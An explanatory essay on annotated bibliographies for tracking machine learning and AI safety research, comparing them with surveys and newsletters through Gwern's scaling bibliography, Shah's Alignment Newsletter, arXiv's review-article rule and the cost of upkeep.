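# Annotated bibliographies for following machine learning and AI safety research

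## What an annotated bibliography is and how it differs from a survey, a review or a newsletter

An annotated bibliography is a list of works with comments on their content, quality or importance. Most of those on machine learning and AI safety are web pages that grow as new papers appear. Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and AI safety is the study of how to keep such programs from doing harm. A curator chooses the works and writes or approves the comments, which are called annotations. An annotation can be an abstract, an excerpt, a summary, a judgement or a mix of these.

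A complete entry has four parts. The reference gives the work's author, year and title, usually with a link. The finding is what the work showed, ideally with a number. The judgement is an assessment of how far to trust the finding, or why it matters. The last part is links to papers that extend, repeat or contradict the finding. Many real entries have only one or two of these. In *Machine Learning Scaling*, a bibliography by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, most lines are bare references, while one 2016 paper with a negative result gets only a judgement: "wrong, but why?"

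Some curators ask for more. Krause, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *The Living Guide of Machine Learning for Particle Physics*, require an annotation for every paper or cluster of papers, and it must explain why the work is there, what it establishes and how it relates to its neighbours. They came to this rule after running a near-complete bibliography of their field from 2020. It had passed 4,000 papers when they froze it on 1 June 2026 and began a selective, annotated guide in its place. Their complaint about the old list was that it could tell a reader "what exists?" but not "what matters, and why?" Newcomers, they found, would rather have a handful of papers to begin with, a couple of tutorials or reviews, and some account of where the subfield sits among its neighbours. (The evidence for this is conversations with researchers, not a count of what readers did.)

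A survey is an article that organises a field's papers into one connected account of the field at the time of publication. According to *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a good survey offers a new way to classify earlier work, a critique of the best current methods, a statement of open problems, and accurate citations to both old and recent papers. In a systematic review, the authors state in advance how they will search for papers, which ones they will include and how they will assess them. A newsletter is a series of dated issues, each covering what has appeared since the last one; the Alignment Newsletter did this for AI safety papers. Authors use "literature review" more loosely, both for surveys and for works that fall between a survey and a list.

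### How many papers there are

Most machine learning papers appear first on arXiv, a free server where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Its *Article statistics for 2025* show 136,823 new computer science articles, or about 375 a day, plus 15,395 that authors filed mainly under another subject. *Authors and titles for January 2026*, arXiv's monthly index for machine learning, has at least 3,460 entries, more than 110 a day.

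Monthly submissions to arXiv across all subjects rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to arXiv's own counts in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent policies, reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month.

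These are counts of submissions, and moderators reject some of them. Part of the growth is padding. Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media, relays arXiv's description of more "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. But reading only what reviewers have accepted doesn't reduce the volume enough. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading conference, grew from fewer than 100 accepted papers in 1987 to about 4,500 in 2024, or about twelve a day. Somebody has to choose which papers to read, and the formats differ mainly in who chooses and what they do with the papers afterwards.

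### One literature in several formats

Research on scaling laws is a good example for comparing these formats, because people have written it up in nearly all of them. A scaling law is a formula relating a model's performance to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it.

Gwern has used four formats. In May 2020 he published *The scaling hypothesis*, a long essay which argues that neural networks gain new abilities as they absorb more data and computation. That October he announced r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for scaling papers and discussion. The topic page *scaling laws* on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety writing appears, dates the announcement to 30 October. He also ran a newsletter, which Gwern (2021) describes as a collation of links and a summary of changes to his site. He published the bibliography on 23 October 2021.

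Gwern (2021) created *My ML Scaling bibliography* because people were again discussing a paper he calls "Thompson et al", and he thought many of them did not know what real scaling-law research looked like. He praises the r/mlscaling subreddit but offers the page to anyone who would like "a slightly more organized and compact approach" than an endlessly growing forum or his essay. The page groups papers under headings such as reinforcement learning, theory and history, with occasional short comments and no overall conclusion. It ends with a pointer to the subreddit for further research.

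A later literature review of scaling laws, also on LessWrong, has a different build. Its author states criteria for inclusion. A paper must date from 2015 or after, and it must do at least one of four things: report a measured scaling law, propose a better formula or fitting method, offer a theory of why scaling works, or connect scaling to the inner properties of models. The author then puts the known laws into one table, summarises what each paper contributed and says what they amount to together. One of the formulas in the review is

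L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Here L is the model's error on data it did not see in training, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become. Researchers fit A, B, a and b to their experimental results, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly the error falls. When the laws are written in a common notation, a reader can compare exponents across tasks, which a list of titles does not allow.

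The difference is easiest to see where both cover the same paper. Gwern's bibliography lists *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) without a comment. The literature review rates its formula as one of the two best available for ranges where a simple power law (a formula of the kind above) stops fitting, but warns that it needs many more fitted values than the other. The bibliography also lists *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the best-known paper in the field, without a comment. A reader of the review learns that Hoffmann and colleagues found its laws suboptimal in 2022, after choosing better training settings and testing at larger scales. Someone who found the 2020 paper through the bibliography and read no further would not know that its result had been superseded.

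One advantage of the list is its range. It includes a 1987 psychology paper and a 2001 paper on language data, both too old for the review's cut-off, and it covers speech recognition, face recognition and board games. But it has no stated rule for what gets in, so a reader can't tell whether a missing paper was rejected or just hasn't been added yet. Shortly after the announcement, a reader asked whether Gwern had left out a DeepMind project on game-playing agents because it was not explicitly about scaling. The reply was "Backlogged", and the paper is now on the page.

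### Which format answers which question

A researcher who wants to know what is new this week needs a newsletter or a feed like r/mlscaling. A survey is no use for this, and a bibliography helps only if its newest entries are easy to find.

An annotated bibliography helps readers answer the question "Which paper showed X?" Suppose someone half remembers that, in a board game, ten times more training can replace fifteen times more computation during play. The paper's title, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, doesn't mention this result, but Gwern's annotation includes both numbers, so a word search of the page finds them in seconds. This is less useful when other tools already find papers well. Krause and colleagues think that finding papers is no longer the hard part in their field, because alerts and search tools do it well. Annotations also can't help with entries that lack them,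 since a reader can search only the titles.

A survey or systematic review weighs papers against one another to work out what the field as a whole shows, which no single entry in an annotated bibliography can do. On scaling, for example, the LessWrong review concludes that error falls predictably over a wide middle range, and that no simple universal law covers transfer, the use of a model trained on one task for a different one.

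| Format | Who selects | Synthesis of findings | Updating | Finding an old item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated bibliography | A curator or small group, often without stated criteria | Little; most comments concern one work | Curator adds or edits entries at any time | Topic headings, tags or a word search |
| Survey | The article's authors, by their own judgement | Yes, in one connected account | Rare; usually someone writes a new survey | Section headings and reference list |
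| Systematic review | Authors, under rules they state in advance | Yes, often with pooled numbers | Authors repeat the search and publish again | List of included studies |
| Newsletter | An editor, from recent work | Seldom beyond a single issue | New issues appear; old ones stay as they were | Search through back issues |
| Feed such as r/mlscaling | Whoever posts, subject to moderators | None, apart from discussion | New posts push older ones down | Site search |

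Real projects mix these forms. Each section of the particle physics guide opens with one or two paragraphs of overview, as a survey might, then recommends three to six tutorials or reviews, and then lists the annotated papers. Each section also gives its writers' names and a date, so readers can see how old the advice is. Lin and colleagues want similar "Dynamic Live Surveys" for computer science generally, which a community would maintain through automatic updates and human curation.

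### How fast reviews age

The best measurement comes from medicine. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) checked 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures from 1995 to 2005 for the first sign that each needed an update. New trials counted as a sign if they changed the statistical significance of a main result or of a finding on deaths, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Substantive changes also counted, such as news of a harm or a caveat that would alter a doctor's decision. The team then measured the time until the first sign with survival analysis, the method that medical researchers use for time until death.

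The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews showed a sign of being out of date within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% on the day they appeared. The delay before publication accounts for much of this. When the team measured from the end of the literature search instead, only 11% showed a sign within two years. Reviews on heart disease went out of date sooner than the rest, as did reviews whose included trials had conflicting results. The team made these judgements without specialists in each topic, so individual cases may be wrong.

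For machine learning, the evidence comes more from researchers' testimony than from measurement. Krause and colleagues write that in 2020 a static review of their field would have gone out of date "within weeks or months". They gave this estimate to explain why they built something else, but the scaling literature gives some support for a short lifespan. A survey from 2021 would have presented the 2020 scaling laws as valid, and a year later they no longer held. Medical trials take years to run, while new machine learning experiments appear daily, so 5.5 years is probably too long an estimate for a machine learning survey.

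Authors usually don't revise their surveys, either. For *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, Fok, Siu and Weld (2025) interviewed 11 computing researchers who had written surveys. The researchers saw the value of keeping a survey current, but found continuous updating unmanageable and got little academic reward for it. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is, but it fits the field's practice of writing new surveys instead of updating old ones.

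### arXiv's rule on review articles

Lin and colleagues counted 10,063 computer science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words like "survey" or "review" in their titles, and the yearly number rose faster after 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They found more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, within about a month. In a sample of ten surveys on one machine learning topic, any two shared about 60–70% of their references. They take this as a hint of machine writing, though a topic with few essential papers would produce some overlap anyway. The growth in reviews also began before chatbots and spans many fields. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) covers 23 fields and finds that the number of systematic reviews grew 40-fold between 2000 and 2024, while the number of ordinary papers grew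 2.6-fold.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) must pass peer review at a journal or conference before they can be submitted to arXiv. It presented this as enforcement of existing rules, under which moderators had accepted such papers at their discretion. arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of reviews each month, and that most were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues", as quoted by 404 Media.

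The complaint is fair against an article presented as a survey. It has less force against a list not presented as one, provided that someone who knows the field chose the entries with a care that mass-produced surveys lack. Avasthi objects to the rule for a different reason, arguing that open-science projects were "starting to build journals by accident" out of anxiety about AI.

The rule also makes surveys older when they reach arXiv's readers, because they must now go through months of peer review first. In the medical sample, much of the early ageing happened in that same period between search and publication. A curator with a website can add a paper on the day it appears, though no reviewer will have checked the annotation.

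## How Gwern's scaling bibliography and link collection are built

Gwern edits *Machine Learning Scaling* by hand. He also keeps a much larger database of annotated links on every subject he follows, and his software uses it to build a page for each topic. The work consists of selecting a paper, annotating it, tagging it by topic, publishing the entry and revising it later. Gwern describes most of this in *Design Of This Website* and the site's *Manual of Style*. Some details of the code come from gwern-net-docs, an unofficial guide to the site as it stood in February 2026, whose writer warns that it still contains mistakes.

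### What the scaling page contains

The page's subtitle comes closest to a rule for choosing papers, describing the contents as papers "showing smooth scaling of neural net performance". That wording favours successful scaling, since a paper in which larger models stopped improving would hardly fit it. The page includes exceptions, such as the 2016 negative result at the top, but its many successes still don't show how often scaling works.

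The page has 123 titles. Many are in one long list without headings. Others are in groups, including key papers on GPT and related language models, eleven titles on reinforcement learning (training by reward), seven on theory and eight historical works. Closely related papers share a line. For example, three papers about image models trained on hashtagged Instagram photos share one comment, that such models scale to billions of images. The section on instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) contains only a link to one of the automatically built topic pages.

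There are only about twenty comments, and several are a single word such as "review". The better ones give a finding in one line. On a 2020 paper about pruning (removing parts of a trained network), Gwern notes that the first large cuts don't hurt performance, but further cuts worsen it along a power law until it levels off in models that are tiny but perform badly.

Fuller annotations appear in pop-ups, which the browser fetches from the server when a reader hovers over a link, according to gwern-net-docs' *annotations.js*. Under a principle Gwern calls "semantic zoom", a reader sees the title first, can then bring up an abstract or excerpts, and can click through to the full text. The pop-up for an arXiv paper usually has the abstract, so many titles that look unannotated have at least that. Because this text loads only on hover, a word search of the page won't find it.

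### One comment compared with its paper

In one of the fullest comments on the page, Gwern notes that *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* used a fast program for graphics chips to show smooth improvement over a millionfold range of computation. He also notes that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins 66% of games, and that ten times more training improves play as much as fifteen times more search during a game.

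In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search looks ahead through possible continuations. Jones chose the game Hex, in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides, because the board is easy to enlarge. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another. He then calculated their Elo ratings from the results. In this system, which is also used in chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning.

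Jones then took the best rating reached at each level of computation. On every board the curve starts flat, rises in a straight line and goes flat again at perfect play. His fit for the rising part is

R = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · S − 4400

Here R is the rating, with perfect play set at zero, C is the number of training operations, and S is the length of the board's side. To keep R at zero when S goes up by one, log₁₀(C) must rise by 430/510, or 0.84, which means about seven times as much computation. A curve fitted only to small boards also predicted the results on larger boards, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more sizes to the fit. His main result, which the title refers to, is that the scaling law itself scales with the size of the problem.

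Gwern's comment leaves this out and covers only the secondary findings, so a reader looking for evidence that cheap experiments can predict the results of expensive ones would not learn that this paper has some.

The numbers Gwern gives are close to the paper's but lack its conditions. The 66% chance of winning applies only on the rising part of the curve, because extra computation can't improve on perfect play. It is also an approximation, which Jones gives as "2/3" because that is easy to remember. By the formula, doubling the computation adds about 150 rating points, which is a 70% chance of winning on the usual Elo scale. The figure for exchanging training for search comes from the 9×9 board, and the exchange stops once the search has shrunk to a single position. The six orders of magnitude do not appear in Jones's text. His limits on training computation run from 10¹² operations on the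 smallest board to 10¹⁷ on the largest, which is five orders of magnitude, though every run passed through lower values. Gwern may have read the six off a graph.

The comment does add one thing missing from the abstract, which helps explain how one person could afford to do a study of this kind. Jones ran both the rules of Hex and the tree search on the graphics card, and a program could learn perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours on a single card.

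There is no judgement in the comment, and no link to later work. Jones himself cautions that such smooth curves could be peculiar to Hex. There is now some evidence on that point: according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, and with the size of the network as well as with computation. The scaling page lists neither work. An entry with all four parts (reference, finding, judgement and links) could still be short:

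> "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games" (Jones 2021) trains AlphaZero agents to play Hex and shows that results on small boards predict the computation needed on larger ones, which grows about 7× with each step in board size. Below perfect play, an agent with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of games. On 9×9 boards, 10× more training replaces about 15× more search. The experiments cover only one game on small boards, but Neumann & Gros found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago.

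### Four kinds of annotation

The database has more than 20,000 annotations, according to gwern-net-docs' *GTX.hs*. Each has fields for the link's address, title, authors, publication date, entry date, identifiers and tags, followed by the text of the annotation. Only the address is required.

Gwern's software fetches Wikipedia summaries for the annotations automatically. For arXiv, two similar servers for biology and medicine, and some journal articles, it can fetch the abstract, which Gwern may then edit. He has to write or paste in everything else. A typical annotation is an abstract followed by excerpts. Commentary, some of it by other people, goes in square brackets.

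Gwern sorts the annotations into four files by quality.

| File | Contents | What a reader can assume |
|---|---|---|
| me.gtx | Gwern's own pages | A summary of his work by its author |
| full.gtx | Hand-curated annotations | Somebody chose or wrote the text |
| half.gtx | A mix of edited and automatic text | Gwern has probably tagged it, but may not have checked the text closely |
| auto.gtx | Fully automatic annotations | Possibly nobody has checked it |

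If a link appears in more than one file, the software uses the version from the file nearest the top of the table. It deletes an automatic entry once a better one exists in half.gtx or full.gtx. An entry can therefore start as an automatically copied abstract and improve over time.

All four kinds can appear on the same topic page, but they deserve different levels of trust. An automatic annotation is usually the authors' own description of their paper, which nobody else has assessed. Jones's abstract, for example, includes the main result that Gwern's comment lacks, but not the caution that the pattern might be special to Hex. A reader who took the abstract for Gwern's assessment would think that an outsider had endorsed the claim. Gwern's search tool labels each entry with its file, as gwern-net-docs' *annotation-dump.hs* shows. Readers of the website can look for square brackets and treat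 an abstract without any as only the authors' description.

### From a command to a published entry

A tag is a topic label, and one entry can have several. Gwern adds them with a short command that he uses much as other people use bookmarks. His example is an arXiv paper from June 2021. He types "gwt", the paper's address and two abbreviated tags, "attention/compression" and "t5". The software then does the following:

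1. It creates an entry and fetches the paper's metadata from arXiv.
2. It cleans up the formatting, for example by breaking a long abstract into paragraphs.
3. It computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The site uses embeddings to recommend similar links.
4. It puts the paper in a queue for local archiving.
5. It expands the abbreviations into full tags. "t5" becomes "ai/nn/transformer/t5", which places the paper under a particular language model, within transformers, within neural networks, within AI.

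Gwern has typed one line and decided that the paper is worth keeping and where it belongs. He has not yet written anything about it, so the annotation is no better than the abstract.

Gwern assumes that "every link dies someday", so the site makes its own copies of most of the pages it links to. Without a copy, nobody could check an annotation after the original page disappears. He also prefers to link to the full text and, in a long PDF, to the relevant page, so one entry can cover a single passage. For instance, the *‘RL scaling’ directory* has an entry for page 13 of a report on a program that plays the video game Dota 2, because that page deals with one technical question about training.

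A program collects all the annotations with a given tag and lists them, newest first, on a page called a tag directory. The page starts with Gwern's introduction to the topic, if there is one, followed by links to broader, narrower and related tags. Wikipedia articles come after the annotations, followed by a miscellaneous section for links without basic details such as a title or date. The page ends with a bibliography that combines the links from all the annotated entries.

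This order depends on complete records. Two entries called "Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference", the subject of Jones's second finding, have no author or date, so they sit near the end of the RL scaling list, below a work from 1985. The choice of tag also matters, since a reader who checks only the list for AI scaling in general will miss Jones's paper, which is in the RL scaling directory.

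### How the scaling page went out of date

The titles on the scaling page have this distribution by year:

| Year of the work | Titles |
|---|---|
| Before 2015 | 8 |
| 2015–2019 | 16 |
| 2020 | 19 |
| 2021 | 68 |
| 2022 | 9 |
| 2023 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 |
| 2025–2026 | 0 |
| No year given | 2 |

More than half of the entries come from 2021, the year Gwern announced the page, and he almost stopped adding to it after 2022. The most serious gap is the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained, which corrected the 2020 scaling laws. Gwern was still updating the page when it came out, since he added *Flamingo*, a paper on images and text from slightly later that year. So the list was already missing a central result while it still looked current. The *Manual of Style* has a format for repairing an old entry, a bracketed note beginning with "As of" and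 a date. The 2020 paper has no such note, though one would have been enough to warn readers.

The *‘AI scaling’ directory* is far more up to date. In July 2026 it had 18 links dated that year, including one from 4 June. It lists Chinchilla, a 2024 attempt to replicate its analysis, and another 2024 paper that tries to explain why the 2020 and 2022 results disagreed. It also lists the hand-kept bibliography as an entry.

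But the directory is less selective. Only about half of the 18 links are research. The others include a newspaper story about founders leaving the company xAI and an essay on science fiction written by programmers. Chinchilla is one of more than 400 links in date order, so its position doesn't show how important it is. The "Key GPT papers" group on the old page would be a better starting point for a newcomer if it were complete.

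Gwern still adds links to his collection. On 3 December 2026, the *‘newest links’ tag*, which shows his latest additions on all subjects, had 81 links to other people's work, ranging from an 1894 poem by Kipling to AI papers from 2026. Nineteen had no author or year listed, so some of the annotation was unfinished.

### Why tags replaced hand-kept lists, and how tags fail

Gwern moved to tags to avoid duplicating work. He had published two large datasets, including an archive of darknet markets, and wanted to list every paper that used them. For each new paper, he had to add a link to the list by hand and then annotate and tag the paper. Now he gives each dataset its own tag and inserts the tag's contents into the page, so a paper appears there as soon as he tags it. This is probably also why the scaling page stopped growing, though he doesn't say so. Papers still have to be added to that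 page separately, while the AI scaling directory updates without that step.

In Gwern's account, a tag system is easy to start and works well for the first few hundred or thousand links, but then the owner falls behind on maintaining it. Some tags grow until they contain "half the world", while others have a single entry. Both kinds are nearly useless, because a reader still has to search through a huge tag and finds nothing related in a tag with one entry. As the neglected work piles up, the owner becomes less willing to look at it. Gwern sees the same pattern on many blogs, where every post has one tag that all the posts share and another that is never used again.

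The upkeep is slow because it means going back over old entries. To split an overgrown tag, somebody has to read through the list, think of better categories and re-label the items one by one. Gwern says this can take several hours. A new tag also has to be added to relevant old entries. When he created one for the novelist Frank Herbert, he extracted the links from his two pages about *Dune*, searched the database for annotations that mentioned them, removed those that already had the tag and went through the rest by eye.

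Gwern also tried a rule that gave every link on a certain page the same tag, but he removed it because it tagged too many things. He still uses simpler rules, such as one that tags everything from a website devoted to a single subject. He expects language models to take over much of the remaining work.

The AI scaling directory has more than 400 links on subjects from weather forecasting to company news, and is starting to look like one of the huge tags that Gwern describes. The large tag systems he considers successful are those of Wikipedia and Archive of Our Own, a site with more than ten million works of fan fiction. Both rely on dedicated volunteers to merge, split and correct tags, whereas Gwern has to do most of this work himself.

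## What such lists cost and what researchers and readers gain

Few curators record how long their lists take. Rohin Shah did, and his Alignment Newsletter is the best-documented case in AI safety. Shah launched it in April 2018, as a PhD student at Berkeley, to tell researchers each week which new work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) they should read. He was already summarising papers for his own notes and had tried the format on colleagues for almost two months.

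A year later, Shah said he saw himself as the keeper of "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" who also sent out a log of the changes, although readers knew him for the weekly summaries. A script generated each email from the spreadsheet. The project was therefore an annotated bibliography as well as a newsletter, with summaries and Shah's opinions as the annotations.

### Hours, readers and helpers

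In 2019, each issue took Shah about 15 hours. Two other writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, together added two to five hours. Shah would have read and summarised some of the papers anyway, so he also estimated how many extra hours he spent only because the newsletter existed. These rose from four or five a week to eight to ten, as he became less keen to read so many papers for himself. Over the first year he spent 700–800 hours, of which 300–400 were extra. The extra hours alone were about as many as he had spent on two research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks.

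Shah published audience figures twice. The last row of this table multiplies his subscriber numbers by his click rates.

| | April 2019 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | About 4% |
| Opens per issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People clicking a link, per issue | About 90–130 | About 100 |

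The audience more than doubled, but the number of people who clicked through to a paper hardly changed. One reason may be that by 2021 Shah was writing fewer of what he called "advertisements" and more "explanations". An advertisement states the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation also gives the key insights, with examples and definitions of the jargon, so that readers can learn them without opening it. A low click rate could therefore mean that readers were learning enough from the summaries, but it could also mean that people were losing interest.

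In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped to one issue a fortnight, and Shah advertised for contributors. Six people joined and the weekly schedule returned. Most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries and then gradually stopped. By early 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped and the others wrote only occasionally, so he was again producing most of the content. He still considered the recruitment a success, but he expected to have to repeat it periodically to keep getting help.

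In 2019 Shah was committing to only three months of issues at a time. The newsletter lasted at least three more years and has since stopped. EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists more than 2,600 subscribers as of May 2022 and still describes Shah as running the newsletter.

### When the work pays for itself

A rough calculation shows how much use a list needs. Suppose a curator writes 500 entries and each takes 10 minutes. Suppose also that finding a half-remembered result takes 15 minutes without the list and one minute with it, so that each reuse saves 14 minutes. All these numbers are assumptions, but the formula works for any others:

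reuses needed = (entries × minutes per entry) ÷ minutes saved per reuse

The entries take 5,000 minutes, or 83 hours, to write, and the list has to be reused about 357 times to save that much time. Someone who consults it twice a week will need almost three and a half years to break even. Upkeep makes this take longer. If the curator spends one minute per entry per year on dead links and outdated claims, that adds about eight hours of work a year, which takes another 36 reuses to recover.

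Shah's own use of his spreadsheet falls well short of this standard. He consulted it a couple of times a week, or about 100 times a year, to recall what he had thought of a paper, write literature reviews, or find something he vaguely remembered. If each lookup saved 14 minutes, he would have saved 23 hours, compared with 300–400 extra hours of work.

The next table shows how many lookups by other people would make up the difference for the same 500 entries, depending on how often the curator uses the list. The last column is for readers who don't know how the list is organised and so save only five minutes per lookup.

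| Curator's own reuses | Reader lookups needed at 14 minutes saved | Reader lookups needed at 5 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 357 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 257 | 720 |
| 200 | 157 | 440 |

In 2019, an issue of the newsletter took 15–20 hours to write and about 450 people opened it, so each of them had to save only two or three minutes to make up for the writing time. But many people who open an email don't read it, and a summary saves time only for those who would otherwise have looked for the paper or read it. Shah estimated that the whole field had 100–200 researchers. If only 100 readers per issue saved any time, each had to save 9–12 minutes, which is still less than it takes to read one paper properly.

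The calculation leaves out what the curator learns by writing the entries. It also values an hour of a reader's time and an hour of the curator's equally, and a researcher who gives up 300 hours of research for other people's convenience may disagree with that.

### Gwern's case against keeping notes

Gwern, who has written more than most people about how to organise links, thinks most people shouldn't bother organising them. In *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure*, he comments on the decline of Roam, a note-taking program that had a devoted following. He also criticises the Zettelkasten, a large collection of linked notes like the one the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used to write his books.

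Gwern argues that most notes are never worth the time they take to write and later maintain, since somebody has to fix links, correct errors and update old statements. A few turn out to be valuable, possibly decades later, when the owner needs them for an essay. Someone who publishes constantly will find those few and get ideas from other notes along the way, but someone who seldom writes gets neither benefit. Gwern says that for such people old notes are about as useful as "exact itemized grocery store receipts from 5 years ago", and that their lives improve when they eventually delete the collection.

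*Use case for the Zettelkasten* (Writing Slowly, 2025), a post on a blog about note-making, replies to Gwern. It objects above all to his proposed remedy, software that does the thinking for the user. The blogger thinks the effort of making notes is valuable in itself, because it is thinking, and that people don't need to justify something as basic as writing down and linking their ideas. The blogger adds that a Zettelkasten helped with writing and publishing a book on Japanese ways of learning.

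The book is weak evidence against Gwern, since "are you writing a book?" is one of his own tests for who needs such a system. The point about effort is stronger. If a researcher comes to understand a paper by summarizing it, the 10 minutes were worthwhile even if nobody looks at the entry again. But that only justifies writing the summary, not tagging it, publishing it and maintaining it for years.

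Gwern easily passes his own test, since his *'AI safety' tag* page alone lists ten pieces that he wrote. But it is hard to show how much his collection contributed to them. His best-known essay on scaling dates from May 2020, 17 months before he published the scaling bibliography, so only his earlier collecting could have helped him write it. He has since revised the essay, and its list of links now has 241 items, including some papers from 2022. The later collection may have helped with those additions.

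### Databases, annual reviews and a monthly newsletter

Shah's spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018, and he often skipped good work on the mathematical theory of agents because he found it hard to understand. Riedel and Deibel tried to be more complete in their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). In the first version, from December 2020, they aimed to include nearly all the formal research that safety organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 items. They also included about 570 other items, collected less systematically.

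The database had citation counts but no comments on the papers, though Riedel and Deibel hoped to add comments later. Their software could turn a paper's identifier into a full reference with one click, but the database still took a lot of work, mostly corresponding with authors and deciding whether each paper was really about safety. It was a side project for them, and they suggested that a graduate student might maintain it for a year, also as a side project.

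In 2021 Ozzie Gooen, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, built a search site for the database in a few weeks and included Shah's summaries. The data still ended in December 2020, and readers later asked for newer papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) likewise describes earlier catalogues in general as incomplete, out of date and hard to process by computer.

The field kept growing in the meantime. By an automated count, safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026.

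An annual review has lasted better. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, began from the complaint that existing overviews of the field were mostly too old to guide anyone. The third and latest, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its team at Arb Research, a consultancy, collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. They grouped these by research agenda, briefly described each agenda, and also listed agendas that had become inactive. Unlike Riedel and Deibel, they had a grant for the work.

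The team spent about two hours on each of roughly 80 entries, or about 160 hours in total, less than a quarter of what Shah spent in his first year. They call the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of what it covers. Readers have also found mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, a company whose research has its own entry, pointed out that the three works listed there had correct links but invented titles, and that a critique listed beside them did not exist. The team say they are considering updating the review continuously instead of annually.

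Johannes Gasteiger's monthly *AI Safety at the Frontier*, which was still running in November 2026, is the nearest equivalent to Shah's newsletter for news of individual papers. *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (Gasteiger, 2026) covers monitoring at OpenAI and simulated tests of AI control, among other subjects. The newsletter is narrower than Shah's. According to *Paper Highlights February 25* (2025), it deals mainly with machine learning papers and the most advanced models, and each issue has a paper of the month followed by shorter highlights.

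Many highlights are a single sentence, what Shah calls an advertisement. One in *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI partway through training cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. That is enough for a researcher in the area to decide to open the paper. Citing the numbers from the sentence alone would be risky, because it leaves out which model the experimenters used and how they measured misalignment.

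None of this is the searchable, annotated and current database that Riedel and Deibel had in mind. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a newcomer to the field describes using a language model to build such a database after finding no clear way to locate the papers relevant to a project.

### What readers say they gain

Most of the evidence that these lists help comes from people who liked one enough to comment on it. One subscriber to the Alignment Newsletter wrote that without it they wouldn't know how to find all the relevant new work. Another, with no technical background, used it to keep a rough picture of the field. A student learned the subject by looking up whatever was unfamiliar in the summaries. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* called the database "extremely helpful" for finding papers they would probably have missed.

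An annotated bibliography may save a researcher an hour of searching. It doesn't save newcomers time, because they would not have done the search, but it shows them what the field contains. Shah wrote for technical researchers, but most of his subscribers turned out to be other people. When he picked 25 of them at random, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the long-term risks of AI, three were students, and five he could not identify at all. He found it very hard to work out why the people he didn't already know had subscribed.

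Shah was unsure that the newsletter was worth the time. His best guess in 2019 was that it was, mainly because researchers kept thanking him and because it might lead them to follow work outside their specialities. He also thought there was a real chance that he would change his mind if he understood what readers got out of it. He wrote that he would have stopped if the only benefit had been to his reputation. He was no more certain two years later, after the newsletter had gained some 1,500 subscribers.

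Some people also seem to admire annotations without needing them. One person who tried Gooen's search site praised Shah's summaries, because commentary on a paper is hard to find through Google Scholar, but did not expect to use the site. Gwern provides a separate list of all the links on each of his pages, with their annotations, and thinks few readers use it. One reader did tell him, to his delight, that these lists were among their favourite things on the site.

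This evidence is thin, but it fits the break-even calculation, in which a few hundred useful lookups can justify a list even if many visitors are indifferent to it. None of these curators counted useful lookups, which would be a better guide to a list's value than the number of subscribers.

### When many readers rely on one curator

Readers who save time by relying on a curator also take on the curator's blind spots. By 2021 Shah had firmer views about alignment and summarised fewer papers, and he admitted that he was selecting articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of the subject. He said other researchers would probably choose quite a different set. He warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, and added that when a paper hadn't impressed him, his opinion of it almost always rose after he talked to its authors.

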